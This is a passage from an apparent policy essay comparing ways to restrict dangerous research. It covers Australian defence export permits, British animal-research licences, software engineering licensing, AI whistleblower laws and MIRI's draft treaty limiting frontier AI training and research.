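The new offences all depend on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, which covers military items in Part 1 and items with both civil and military uses in Part 2. Controlled technology is the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed product. *Export Control Changes* (2024), guidance from the permit office, Defence Export Controls, explains that this includes instruction, skills, training and working knowledge as well as documents.

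| Section | What a person may not do without a permit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10A | Supply technology to a foreign person inside Australia | The whole list |
| 10B | Pass on, outside Australia, goods or technology that originally needed a permit to leave Australia | Military items (except firearms) and the more sensitive dual-use items |
| 10C | Help or train a foreign person abroad, if the helper is an Australian who is also abroad | Military items only |

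Under Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024*, each offence carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of 2,500 penalty units (A$825,000 in late 2024), or both. The Act came into force on 1 September 2024, and the offences applied from 1 March 2025.

Section 10C covers an Australian who goes abroad to teach foreign pilots to fly a military aircraft, which is close to what the United States accuses Daniel Duggan of doing. The Act also repealed an exception that let Australians pass controlled technology to someone overseas by speaking, as long as the technology was not for a military or weapons use. The guidance lists no equivalent exception for conversations inside Australia.

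Prosecutors have an easier task than in Roth's case, because the Act does not require wilfulness. They do not have to show that the researcher knew sharing the material was a crime. Under Australia's general criminal code, they have to show that she meant to share it and was at least reckless about the other elements of the offence. For example, she might have known there was a substantial risk that the design was on the list and shared it anyway.

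### What the universities won

The Department of Defence had earlier sought power to control how all technology developed in Australia was sold or exported. An independent review rejected that bid, according to iTnews' *Australian university chiefs applaud restraint in Defence trade controls review*. The 2024 law covered only technology on a list, and the universities concentrated on getting exemptions from it.

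Public consultation on the draft bill lasted only 11 days in November 2023 and drew 58 submissions. The existing research exemption covered only "basic scientific research", meaning work with no practical aim. The University of Sydney (2023) warned of significant consequences for universities' missions and competitiveness unless the government widened the exemption. ATSE, the national academy of technology and engineering, and the Australian Academy of Science urged Parliament not to proceed until the exemption was clarified. They feared that researchers unsure what it covered would avoid some collaborations. Universities Australia, the universities' main lobby group, said in *Further consultation needed on defence trade controls amendments* (2023) that the bill endangered research with countries outside AUKUS and left too much detail to later regulations.

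The government conceded several of these points. It widened the research exemption to cover applied as well as basic work, on terms close to the American fundamental research exclusion, and Parliament put the new definition in the Act. The government also limited section 10C to military items and put a time limit on section 10B, which stops applying six or twelve months after an item leaves Australia, depending on the item's sensitivity. But the universities got less time to prepare than they expected, as the Act allowed a six-month grace period instead of the 12 months described in the department's analysis.

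Nationality matters most for work inside Australia. A researcher there can share most listed technology without a permit with citizens and permanent residents of 31 countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and India, but not China or Singapore. When technology leaves Australia, the broadest exemption covers only the United Kingdom and the United States, and the sender must first register and notify the permit office. Australians abroad can provide most military services to British, American, Canadian and New Zealand recipients in those countries. A separate list excludes some technologies from all these exemptions.

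Exemptions by nationality reduce the number of permits, but they put nearly all the remaining burden on people from unlisted countries. A professor choosing between a German and a Chinese applicant knows that only the Chinese applicant might need a permit. The Australian Department of Defence acknowledged that universities and companies might lose interest in hiring foreigners, but thought the effect was unlikely to be significant because the rules would affect less than 0.13 percent of the workforce and 2 percent of postgraduate research students. I find this only partly reassuring, since those people are probably concentrated in a few fields, where one laboratory may have several of them.

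### One researcher's project

Defence Export Controls' guidance gives the example of an engineer at an Australian university who leads a commercial project to develop a hypersonic vehicle. Her team includes a German, an Indian and two Chinese citizens, one of whom is a permanent resident of Australia. She plans to publish the vehicle's outer shape but not its internal design.

She first checks whether the work is on the list. Her university's export control office can help her read the entries, but she knows the technology better than its staff do. If they can't agree, she can ask the government for an assessment. The University of Queensland's *Important changes to export controls*, for example, explains the rules to its researchers.

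The university then checks everyone's nationality in its staff and student records. The German and the Indian come from listed countries. The Chinese citizen with permanent residence counts as an Australian. The other Chinese citizen, a doctoral student, is the only person who may need a permit.

Next the engineer looks for an exemption that covers the student. Her work on the outer shape should qualify as fundamental research if no sponsor has restricted it for security reasons, in which case she can share it with him. The internal design doesn't qualify, because she plans to keep it secret. A suitable security clearance would also exempt the student, but he has none.

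She or the university therefore applies for a permit through an online portal. Although the Act lets one application cover a whole project, the permit office requires a separate section 10A permit for each recipient. If she presented the internal design at an invitation-only meeting in Melbourne, she would need a permit for every attendee from an unlisted country who had no other exemption.

Officials decide whether giving the student the design would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. They consider, among other things, whether the design might reach a country under sanctions or contribute to serious human rights abuses. A mid-level official can approve the application but must refer it to someone more senior if sharing the design looks harmful. If officials refuse the application, they must notify the engineer of the reasons.

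While she waits, the university has to keep the internal design in a folder the student can't open. When the department estimated the costs, it assumed that processing would take 18 to 41 days on average. That delay is tolerable for a student starting a three-year doctorate, but it would be a serious problem if he had joined to fix a fault before next week's test.

If she gets the permit, she has to record what she shared, with whom and when, and keep the records for five years. She must also keep records of the controlled material she shares with the German and the Indian, even though she doesn't need a permit to share it with them. Failing to keep these records is an offence. Fundamental research needs no records because the law doesn't treat it as controlled technology.

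The university does most of the checking, but the engineer remains liable for what she shares herself. The Act treats the university as the supplier if it gives a foreign employee access to the folder, but she is the supplier if she emails the design to the student from her laptop. The university's approval does not replace a permit, though if its export office had wrongly told her she didn't need one, prosecutors would struggle to show that she was reckless. Section 10A does not punish the student for receiving the design.

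The authorities look for breaches using audits, data analysis and intelligence reports, and they encourage people to report their own mistakes. According to the guidance, officials normally respond to accidental breaches with education and advice, and reserve prosecution for deliberate ones. Scientists who fear making an error on a form would want roughly this protection, but it is an enforcement policy, not a legal right.

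### What the permits were expected to cost

The Australian Department of Defence estimated that the reform would cost A$93 million over ten years, including A$88 million to run the permit office. Companies, universities and others would spend about A$4 million on compliance. Keeping the old system would have cost A$706 million, mainly because of delays in licensing American goods.

The department expected about 150 new permit applications a year. It based this estimate on the roughly 2,200 applications for deemed-export licences that the United States receives each year, divided by 15 because the American economy is about 15 times the size of Australia's. Australia was already assessing more than 3,000 export applications a year, about 900 of them for the United Kingdom or the United States, where most permits would no longer be needed.

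On these figures, compliance would cost very roughly A$2,700 per new application, or about 34 hours of work at the department's hourly rate. Without the extra exemptions for research and for people from listed countries, the total compliance cost would have more than doubled, to A$9 million.

The estimate of 150 applications a year is shaky, because the size of an economy is a poor guide to how many foreign students work on controlled technology. The department also tested a much higher rate, which by my arithmetic means about 1,300 applications a year, and still found a large net benefit from the reform. But an office staffed for 150 applications a year would take much longer to answer them if it received 1,300.

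The compliance figure also leaves out research that people abandon because of the rules. An earlier estimate suggests that controls on research can cost far more than A$4 million over a decade. The Office of Impact Analysis, which checks the government's cost estimates, recorded that one previous easing of the controls would save A$35.4 million a year. The office rated the department's newer analysis "good practice" in *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2023* (2023), but it was assessing the method, and nobody had yet applied for a permit.

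The government planned to start reviewing the law in 2027, including its permit times and whether the exemptions work. Applicants still seem to need help. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls* (2026) announced an August 2026 training session on how to avoid delays. McHerron (2026), in *Navigating export controls*, described "a complex compliance environment of overlapping rules". Times Higher Education's *Australia to sharpen research security rules* (2026) reported in June that informal links between researchers could also come under the Foreign Arrangements Scheme, a separate system for vetting agreements with foreign governments.

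### Could anyone write a list for AI research?

The Australian system works for the hypersonics engineer because she can look up her technology, her university can check her team, and a government office can give her a binding answer. An AI researcher working alone would have to do all the checking herself. General AI methods probably fall outside the Australian list, as they fall outside most American technology controls, so a legislature that wanted to cover them would have to write new entries.

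Some of those entries would be fairly easy to write. A list could include the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, or the code that trained it, and a researcher would know whether she had either. An entry for "methods that greatly improve training efficiency" would be much harder to follow, because she can't tell whether an idea qualifies until she has tested it, and by then she has usually discussed it with much of her team. A more precise entry would be easier to follow, but rival laboratories could use it to learn which methods were worth copying.

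Keeping the list current would be even harder. Australia takes most of its entries from lists that groups of countries negotiate, and the Australian Government (2024) describes consulting affected companies and researchers before it takes a position on each proposal, which is sensible for radar and body armour. But the main group for conventional arms and dual-use technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new entries. ChatGPT was released between the 2021 and 2024 editions of the Australian list that the guidance refers to.

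An AI list would probably need a national agency that could add an entry within weeks. A time limit like the one in section 10B could stop old entries from piling up, with each lapsing after six months unless the agency renewed it. Frequent changes would make the list harder to follow, so the agency would have to notify laboratories directly rather than expect every researcher to keep checking a website.

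The research exemption would also need rethinking. The hypersonics engineer needs a permit to show her secret design to one Chinese student, but she might need none if she intended to publish it. This protects open science, and governments can still restrict the military projects they pay for, but it makes little sense for an AI method that would be dangerous in anybody's hands. The exemption also suits AI poorly because the field works mostly in code, and the Act expressly exempts "technology" produced by fundamental research but not software. Published software is generally free of controls, but a team sharing unpublished code might not be able to rely on the exemption.

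An AI permit office would also know less than its Australian counterpart about the cases it had to decide. In a statement on an earlier bill, the Australian Department of Defence (2019) argued that the government has to issue permits because universities and companies can't know whether a recipient has links to weapons programmes, while officials may have secret intelligence about those links. But the people who know most about whether an AI experiment is too dangerous to run are usually the ones asking for the permit. The office would need its own AI experts to challenge the applicants, and enough of them to give an answer before the applicants lost patience.

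## Professional licences and codes of conduct

Anyone in Britain who wants to operate on a laboratory rat needs a personal licence from the government, whether she works for a university, a drug company or herself. The licence controls who may do the experiment, unlike Australia's permits, which control who may learn about a technology. She therefore needs it even if everyone in the laboratory is British and nobody shares anything with outsiders. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013, but hardly anyone took it. The main difference is that nearly every programmer can legally work without a licence, whereas a biologist can't legally do these experiments without one.

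### A licence for the person, the project and the place

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living vertebrates other than humans, along with octopuses and their relatives. Broadly, it regulates any scientific procedure that may cause an animal at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a skilfully given injection. An experiment normally needs three licences. The personal licence allows someone to carry out particular kinds of procedure on particular species, the project licence authorises a programme of work, and the establishment licence covers the place where the work is done. Inspectors weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit of the research before a project licence is granted.

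At the end of 2024 there were 13,311 active personal licences, 2,315 project licences and 134 licensed establishments, according to the Animals in Science Regulation Unit, the Home Office body that runs the system in England, Scotland and Wales.

Suppose a biologist joins a London laboratory to do surgery on rats. *Personal and project licences*, the part of the Act on qualifications, requires her to be at least 18 and normally requires an endorsement from someone at the laboratory who knows her training and character. She must also pass the courses listed in the Home Office's *Guidance for training and continuous professional development under ASPA* (2023), which cover the law, ethics, rat biology, handling, humane killing, anaesthesia and surgery. Even with a licence, she works under supervision until the laboratory judges that she can operate alone. Her licence has no expiry date, but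 the government must review it at least every five years.

An animal researcher who operated without a licence could go to prison for up to two years under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*. The penalty clause does not mention intent, but someone who reasonably believed, after checking, that a project licence covered the work has a defence. A project leader also commits an offence by knowingly letting someone under their control exceed a licence. A boss who orders such work is therefore liable along with the researcher who does it, which partly answers the objection that personal duties punish employees for their employers' decisions.

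The unit confirmed 146 breaches in 2024, at 45 establishments. Laboratories reported 101 of these themselves. The unit learned of another 36 from reports that project leaders must send when an experiment exceeds its authorised limits. Audits found only four. The unit audited 68 establishments that year, ten of them without warning.

Members of Parliament criticised these figures in February 2026. Seamus Logan, who opened the debate, said this could "hardly be described as a robust inspection system" (Hansard, *Animals in Science Regulation Unit*, 2026). Another member complained that the unit had only 8.2 full-time inspectors. She had counted only those who handle licences, but even with the four who worked on compliance, there were about 1,100 licensed researchers for each inspector.

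The large share of self-reports could mean that laboratories are honest or that inspectors miss most of what laboratories hide. Laboratories do have reasons to report themselves, since vets and animal carers often know when something has gone wrong, the unit considers dishonesty when it chooses a penalty, and the penalty is usually mild. In 110 of the 146 cases, the unit only gave advice. It issued 177 remedies in all, 68 of them to personal licence holders. These included 36 letters of reprimand but, on the unit's figures, no suspended or revoked licences.

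In 1997 two employees of Huntingdon Life Sciences, a contract laboratory, pleaded guilty under an older cruelty law to cruelly terrifying dogs, after an undercover journalist filmed them. The case is at least one exception to the complaint by Animal Aid, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming a laboratory animal.

The British system of licensing animal researchers is good evidence that a state can license thousands of individuals without stopping their field. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports that scientists carried out 2,537,507 procedures in 2025. The system is weaker evidence that a regulator could catch a researcher who meant to deceive it.

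### Why so few people took the software engineering exam

In most American states, only a licensed professional engineer may offer engineering services to the public or use the title "engineer" without restriction. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999) explains how Texas applied this rule to software. Speed had been executive director of the state's engineering board, which recognised software engineering as a separate discipline in June 1998. No suitable exam existed, so the board accepted only very experienced applicants, who needed a suitable degree, at least 16 years of engineering work (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers.

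The licence covered less work than its name suggests. Writing the control software for a power station counted as engineering, but writing a bank's accounting system generally didn't. Texas also exempted people who worked only for their full-time employer, on its premises or products. They could design safety-critical software without a licence as long as they didn't call themselves engineers outside the company. Speed recommended "title abstinence", or not using the title "engineer". For most programmers, then, the law restricted what they called themselves more than what work they did.

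Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006. Applicants then had to take an exam in another branch of engineering until 2013, when a software exam became available. The Texas board and several engineering societies had spent years developing it with NCEES, the national council that sets engineering exams. A total of 81 candidates took it in its first five annual sittings. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 it decided to withdraw the software exam after April 2019.

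*NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers, reports that the software exam had 15 first-time takers in April 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's exams, said that few software graduates were taking the general engineering exam that comes first. He added that if state boards weren't regulating the profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam".

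The employee exemption explains much of why so few software developers sat their exam, but not all of it. Many chemical engineers also work for exempt employers, yet more than twenty times as many of them sat theirs, even though America had far more software developers. Chemical engineers had an established route from an accredited degree through the first exam to the licence, whereas software developers had to learn fluid mechanics and thermodynamics for an exam that had little to do with their jobs.

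Their main professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), also opposed the licence. In May 1999 it voted against licensing software engineers, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A year later it withdrew from a joint committee that it thought had become too interested in licensing. The ACM (2002) complained that the exam covered irrelevant topics. Its deeper objection was that the public would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and that nobody knew enough about software to give that assurance.

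John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on the question, gave further reasons against licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* Engineering exams took about three years to update, so a software exam would usually be out of date. The council used only multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of judgement about safety, because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. It was also unclear whether the designers, coders, testers or managers on a large project would need the licence.

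These objections apply at least as strongly to AI. Nobody can certify that an engineer knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, because researchers don't yet know how. The British animal licence avoids this problem by certifying narrower skills, such as anaesthetising a rat, while the project licence covers whether the research is worth doing. An AI licence could likewise certify that someone can run specified safety tests or protect a model's weights from theft, without promising that whatever she builds will be safe.

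### An AI architect who must sign

*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a licensed profession of "AI Architects". Certain AI systems would need an architect's signature at set points in their development and use. The architect would check the data and methods, explain the system to the people it affects, and approve substantial changes. Most programmers would not need a licence, just as only one engineer has to sign the plans for a bridge.

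The architect would have to carry insurance against claims for bad work. NiFhaolain and colleagues found 229 regulated professions in Ireland, 69 of which require such insurance. Work in nearly all of those 69 could damage somebody's health, safety or rights, and so could an AI developer's work. A regulator could discipline an architect who broke the rules, and in serious cases a court could strike her off the register.

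Under the proposal, an architect's professional duties would override her employer's instructions, and the law would protect her from dismissal for fulfilling those duties. In-house lawyers already face a similar conflict. Their only client is their employer, but they must put their duties to the wider public first.

Even if a company can't dismiss an architect for refusing to sign, it has other ways to get a signature. It can pass her over for promotion, give her easier projects or hire a second architect who asks fewer questions. The regulator would learn of a reckless signature only if someone complained or the system did visible harm. The company could still find it hard to replace an architect who refused, because her successor would risk a career by signing. A written refusal in the file would also make it hard to claim ignorance.

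An AI law could also copy the British arrangement and license individuals, projects and establishments, rather than only the person who signs. The engineer who can train a model with a tenth of the usual chips would need a personal licence to work on any very large training run. Her company would need a project licence for each run, and its data centre would need an establishment licence. Her personal duty would still apply if she moved to another employer in the country, and a start-up without licensed staff could not lawfully train a large model.

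Licence fees of just under £5 million funded Britain's system in the year to March 2025. An AI regulator would have to pay its inspectors more, but even several times that sum would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Delay would probably bother the companies more. British inspectors have 40 working days to review a new project application, or 55 for a complex one, and two months is a long time in AI. The scheme would also miss the small experiments in which the engineer first worked out her method, as would a rule on large projects.

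Licensing can also restrict competition, because the people best qualified to set the rules usually already work in the field. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of dentists told beauticians and other non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled against the board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), holding that a board controlled by members of the profession it regulates is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. An AI board staffed by people from three or four large laboratories could write requirements that only those laboratories can afford to meet. Texas's requirement of 16 years of experience would exclude almost everyone who has worked on large language models.

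### Malpractice and the missing standard of care

Licensing is a way to screen people before they start work, whereas malpractice law applies after their work has hurt someone. American courts have generally refused to recognise computer malpractice, partly because programmers are not a licensed profession. The law professor Bryan Choi has asked whether courts should treat AI developers differently. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) criticises most approaches to AI safety for focusing on the systems and neglecting the people who design, test and maintain them.

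If an engineer skips a safety test and the model later helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, a court could judge her in three ways. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for the system pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under ordinary negligence, a jury asks whether a reasonable person would have run the test. Under a professional standard, a court asks whether competent AI developers customarily run it.

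The professional standard can be the easiest for a defendant to meet. If most laboratories skip the test, an engineer who skips it has followed custom and will probably win. But a jury applying ordinary negligence may decide that the whole industry is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Choi's work points out that a professional standard would give AI ethics principles new legal weight, but that ordinary negligence might expose developers to far more liability.

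Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, finds little agreement on what duties AI developers owe the public, which is a serious problem for a standard based on what the profession agrees on. Choi therefore recommends strict liability for now. As AI becomes an ordinary part of society, courts would move to ordinary negligence wherever experts had agreed on basic precautions, and reserve the malpractice standard for questions on which experts still disagree and have to use their judgement.

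Sharma (2025) thinks this is not enough. She wants a full, self-governing profession, and argues that a new standard of care is unlikely to change how people build AI without professional institutions and a change of culture.

Employment law supports her doubts. An American employer is usually liable for harm its staff negligently cause while doing their jobs, and injured people prefer to sue the company because it has more money. The engineer might testify but never pay anything. Malpractice law would then mainly impose duties on companies, unless a licensing body could also discipline the engineer.

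If courts made engineers pay damages, the engineers would need insurance. Knight and Leveson reported that premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year, even for people with a good record. They also feared that juries and insurers would decide what counted as good engineering. An insurer might, for example, reward a test that looks impressive in court over one that finds more faults. No engineer could buy enough insurance to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

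### Does reading a code change what developers do?

Professions also try to influence their members through codes of conduct. Under the ACM's code, computing professionals should avoid harm and report signs of risk, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The ACM can expel a member who violates the code, but the expelled member can keep working.

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios on topics including collecting users' data, reporting problems, code quality and honesty towards customers. They told one group to consider the code when deciding what to do and gave the control group no such instruction. The code had no observed effect on the answers.

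With 168 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. If half the control group chose the more ethical option in a scenario, the code would have had to raise that share to roughly 71 percent to have the same chance of being detected. A code that changed the mind of one developer in twenty might be worth having, but this experiment would probably not have detected its effect.

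There is no well-known replication with a larger sample, but psychologists have tested a related idea on a much larger scale. An influential 2008 experiment found that people cheated less on a puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere et al., 2018) repeated the experiment in 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants and found no reduction in cheating. Reminding people of moral rules seems to have little effect by itself.

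Neither experiment tested a code enforced by penalties, or the effect of a colleague quoting a code in a meeting. A developer who already wants to refuse a task may find the ACM code useful even if reading it would not have changed her mind. Its value to her depends mostly on whether her manager or a court takes it seriously.

### When scientists paused their own work

Biologists have twice agreed to stop specific experiments without any law requiring it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

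The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the NIH turned these into rules for the research it funded. Western scientists appear to have kept to the pause. The technique was new, few laboratories could use it, and the people asking for restraint were leaders in the field who were giving up their own experiments.

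The pause on recombinant DNA research held among scientists who were worried about accidents, but Soviet scientists carried on. Their government had recently set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and violated a treaty the government had signed in 1972. A letter in a Western journal gave these scientists no protection if they refused their government's orders.

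Once the NIH had rules, it could also punish individuals. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Italy and Israel with genetically altered bone marrow, without his university's approval. He still depended on American money, and he lost several federal grants and his position as head of a division.

The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose response to flu resembles ours. In January 2012 they and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it a year later, except in countries that had not yet settled their safety rules, including the United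 States.

No signatory is publicly known to have broken the agreement. But it covered new experiments, not the publication of earlier ones, so both teams published their papers in mid-2012, during the pause. The Dutch government separately tried to control the information by requiring Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence within days.

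An attempt to do the same for AI failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed and launched his own AI company the same year. Berg and Fouchier could stop their own experiments, but most AI researchers who signed could not stop a company's training run, and the companies feared losing ground to one another.

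### Refusing and reporting

An engineer whose employer asks her to help train a model that she believes is too dangerous can resign, refuse or report the company. Even if the ACM code supports her objection, employers in most of the United States can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so she needs a specific legal protection against being dismissed for refusing or reporting.

Courts have occasionally considered whether a professional code can protect an employee who refuses to violate it. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company in New Jersey, objected to testing a medicine that contained saccharin, then suspected of causing cancer. She resigned after the company took her off the project, and sued. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the state's highest court said that a code of ethics could sometimes provide such protection, but ruled against her because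 the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. The ACM code's instruction to avoid harm is about as general as the oath, so an AI engineer who relied on it could expect the same result.

California's ordinary labour law bars employers from punishing an engineer for refusing to take part in a violation of a statute or regulation. Training a dangerous model is mostly legal, so this rule gives her little protection today. If the state required a licence for a training run and the company had none, the company could not legally punish her for refusing to work on it.

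The laws on reporting are further along:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors, trainees and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Covers AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 |
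| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Introduced in May 2025 and apparently still not passed |

SB 53 lets a protected employee report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. If the company punishes an employee, she need only show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

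The greatest weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a protected employee. They may not cover an engineer who develops training methods but isn't responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, even if she is the first to notice the danger. They also exclude contractors. The engineer could use California's general whistleblower law to report a crime or a broken regulation, but not a danger that is legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who reports a danger to a newspaper.

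The European rules cover many more people. They allow someone to go public if, for example, the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower generally has to prove it had another reason. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports to its AI Office. A report must concern a breach of the law. For companies with the most powerful general-purpose models, ignoring a serious risk may be a breach, because the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce such risks. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about her employer's European business, but if she were fired for it, she would have trouble using European law to get her job back.

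The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties, would probably help her most. It would cover her whatever her role on the project and let her report a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. She could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide in time, sue in federal court, which could order the company to reinstate her with double back pay. She could not sign those rights away in a secrecy or arbitration agreement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

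None of the three laws offers whistleblowers a reward, although rewards might also help to uncover breaches of a ban on research. The laws also don't let an engineer stop a training run. If she reports a run on the day it starts, the company can keep training while officials read her complaint. In Britain, by contrast, a biologist who sees a colleague begin surgery without a project licence can report an offence that is already complete, and the inspectors don't have to decide first whether the experiment was dangerous.

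## A draft international ban on some AI research

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier AI development, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that bans the largest training runs and some of the research that makes AI systems more capable. The ban would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would also give engineers who report a dangerous training run a law to cite, which they seldom have today.

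No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't exist. MIRI's *Summary* says in response that policies often lack political will until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes them possible.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would not restrict runs below 10²² operations. Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

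Article VIII adds limits on research. It covers four kinds of work:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing power it needs
- methods of training across scattered computers, outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office, the Research Controls division, would class each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. This exception would not cover the engineer who can train a model with a tenth of the usual chips, because her method is almost exactly what the first item describes.

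The draft would also require governments to stop people from helping with prohibited research. Forbidden help includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The draft is meant to cover, for example, a company in one country that hires a programmer in a second country to operate chips in a third. Unlike export law, it would also apply when everyone involved was American, although free speech protections would limit a ban on teaching and publishing in the United States.

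Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors would read the training code and check that it used only techniques on an official whitelist. An engineer who wanted to use a new technique would have to get it onto the list first, whereas most export rules let her use anything unlisted.

The treaty would bind governments, and each government would then have to bind its own researchers. Article IX requires every country to have an agency that keeps in touch with people working close to the restricted areas, tells them where the limits are and imposes penalties. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which the engineer could use if she found her method while doing permitted work.

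The draft requires only that penalties be proportionate and strong enough to deter. Its notes add that they may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The notes also mention gentler precedents, such as an international centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research from 1994. A similar programme could keep AI researchers from looking for secret employers. Paying 30,000 of them $200,000 each would cost $6 billion a year.

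National legislatures would have to decide what prosecutors must prove about a researcher's state of mind. A researcher to whom the agency had personally explained the rules could hardly claim ignorance of them. Purpose would be harder to prove, as it was in Linwei Ding's case. The draft avoids that problem for illegal training runs by presuming that they aim at superintelligence. That presumption may work between governments, but a criminal court would probably want evidence of the defendant's purpose.

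An earlier version of the text, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter. Its Article VIII covers any improvement in frontier training methods that would raise capabilities or efficiency, however slightly. It also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, with no exemption for particular applications. Under Article IX, governments could monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, and an international agency would interview them. The November draft drops the word "whereabouts" and has the United States and China conduct the interviews. It would restrict fewer researchers, but they would have more room to dispute whether the ban covers their work, because it uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically".

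### Why chip limits would not be enough

A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. By their figures, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. After three years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

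Chip limits might still work if they also stopped people from improving the methods. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by cataloguing 36 innovations used in the early training of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each one, Barnett noted the hardware used in the original paper and, where the paper gave enough detail, added up the computation in its experiments. About half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100s or the equivalent.

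The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, needed much less than that. Its inventors ran their experiments on a machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. One H100 running at half its rated speed could repeat all of them in under a day.

The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, twice as many as those innovations required. The main obstacle to research on that scale would be the ban on the research itself. Counting the people who might break that ban is much harder than counting chips.

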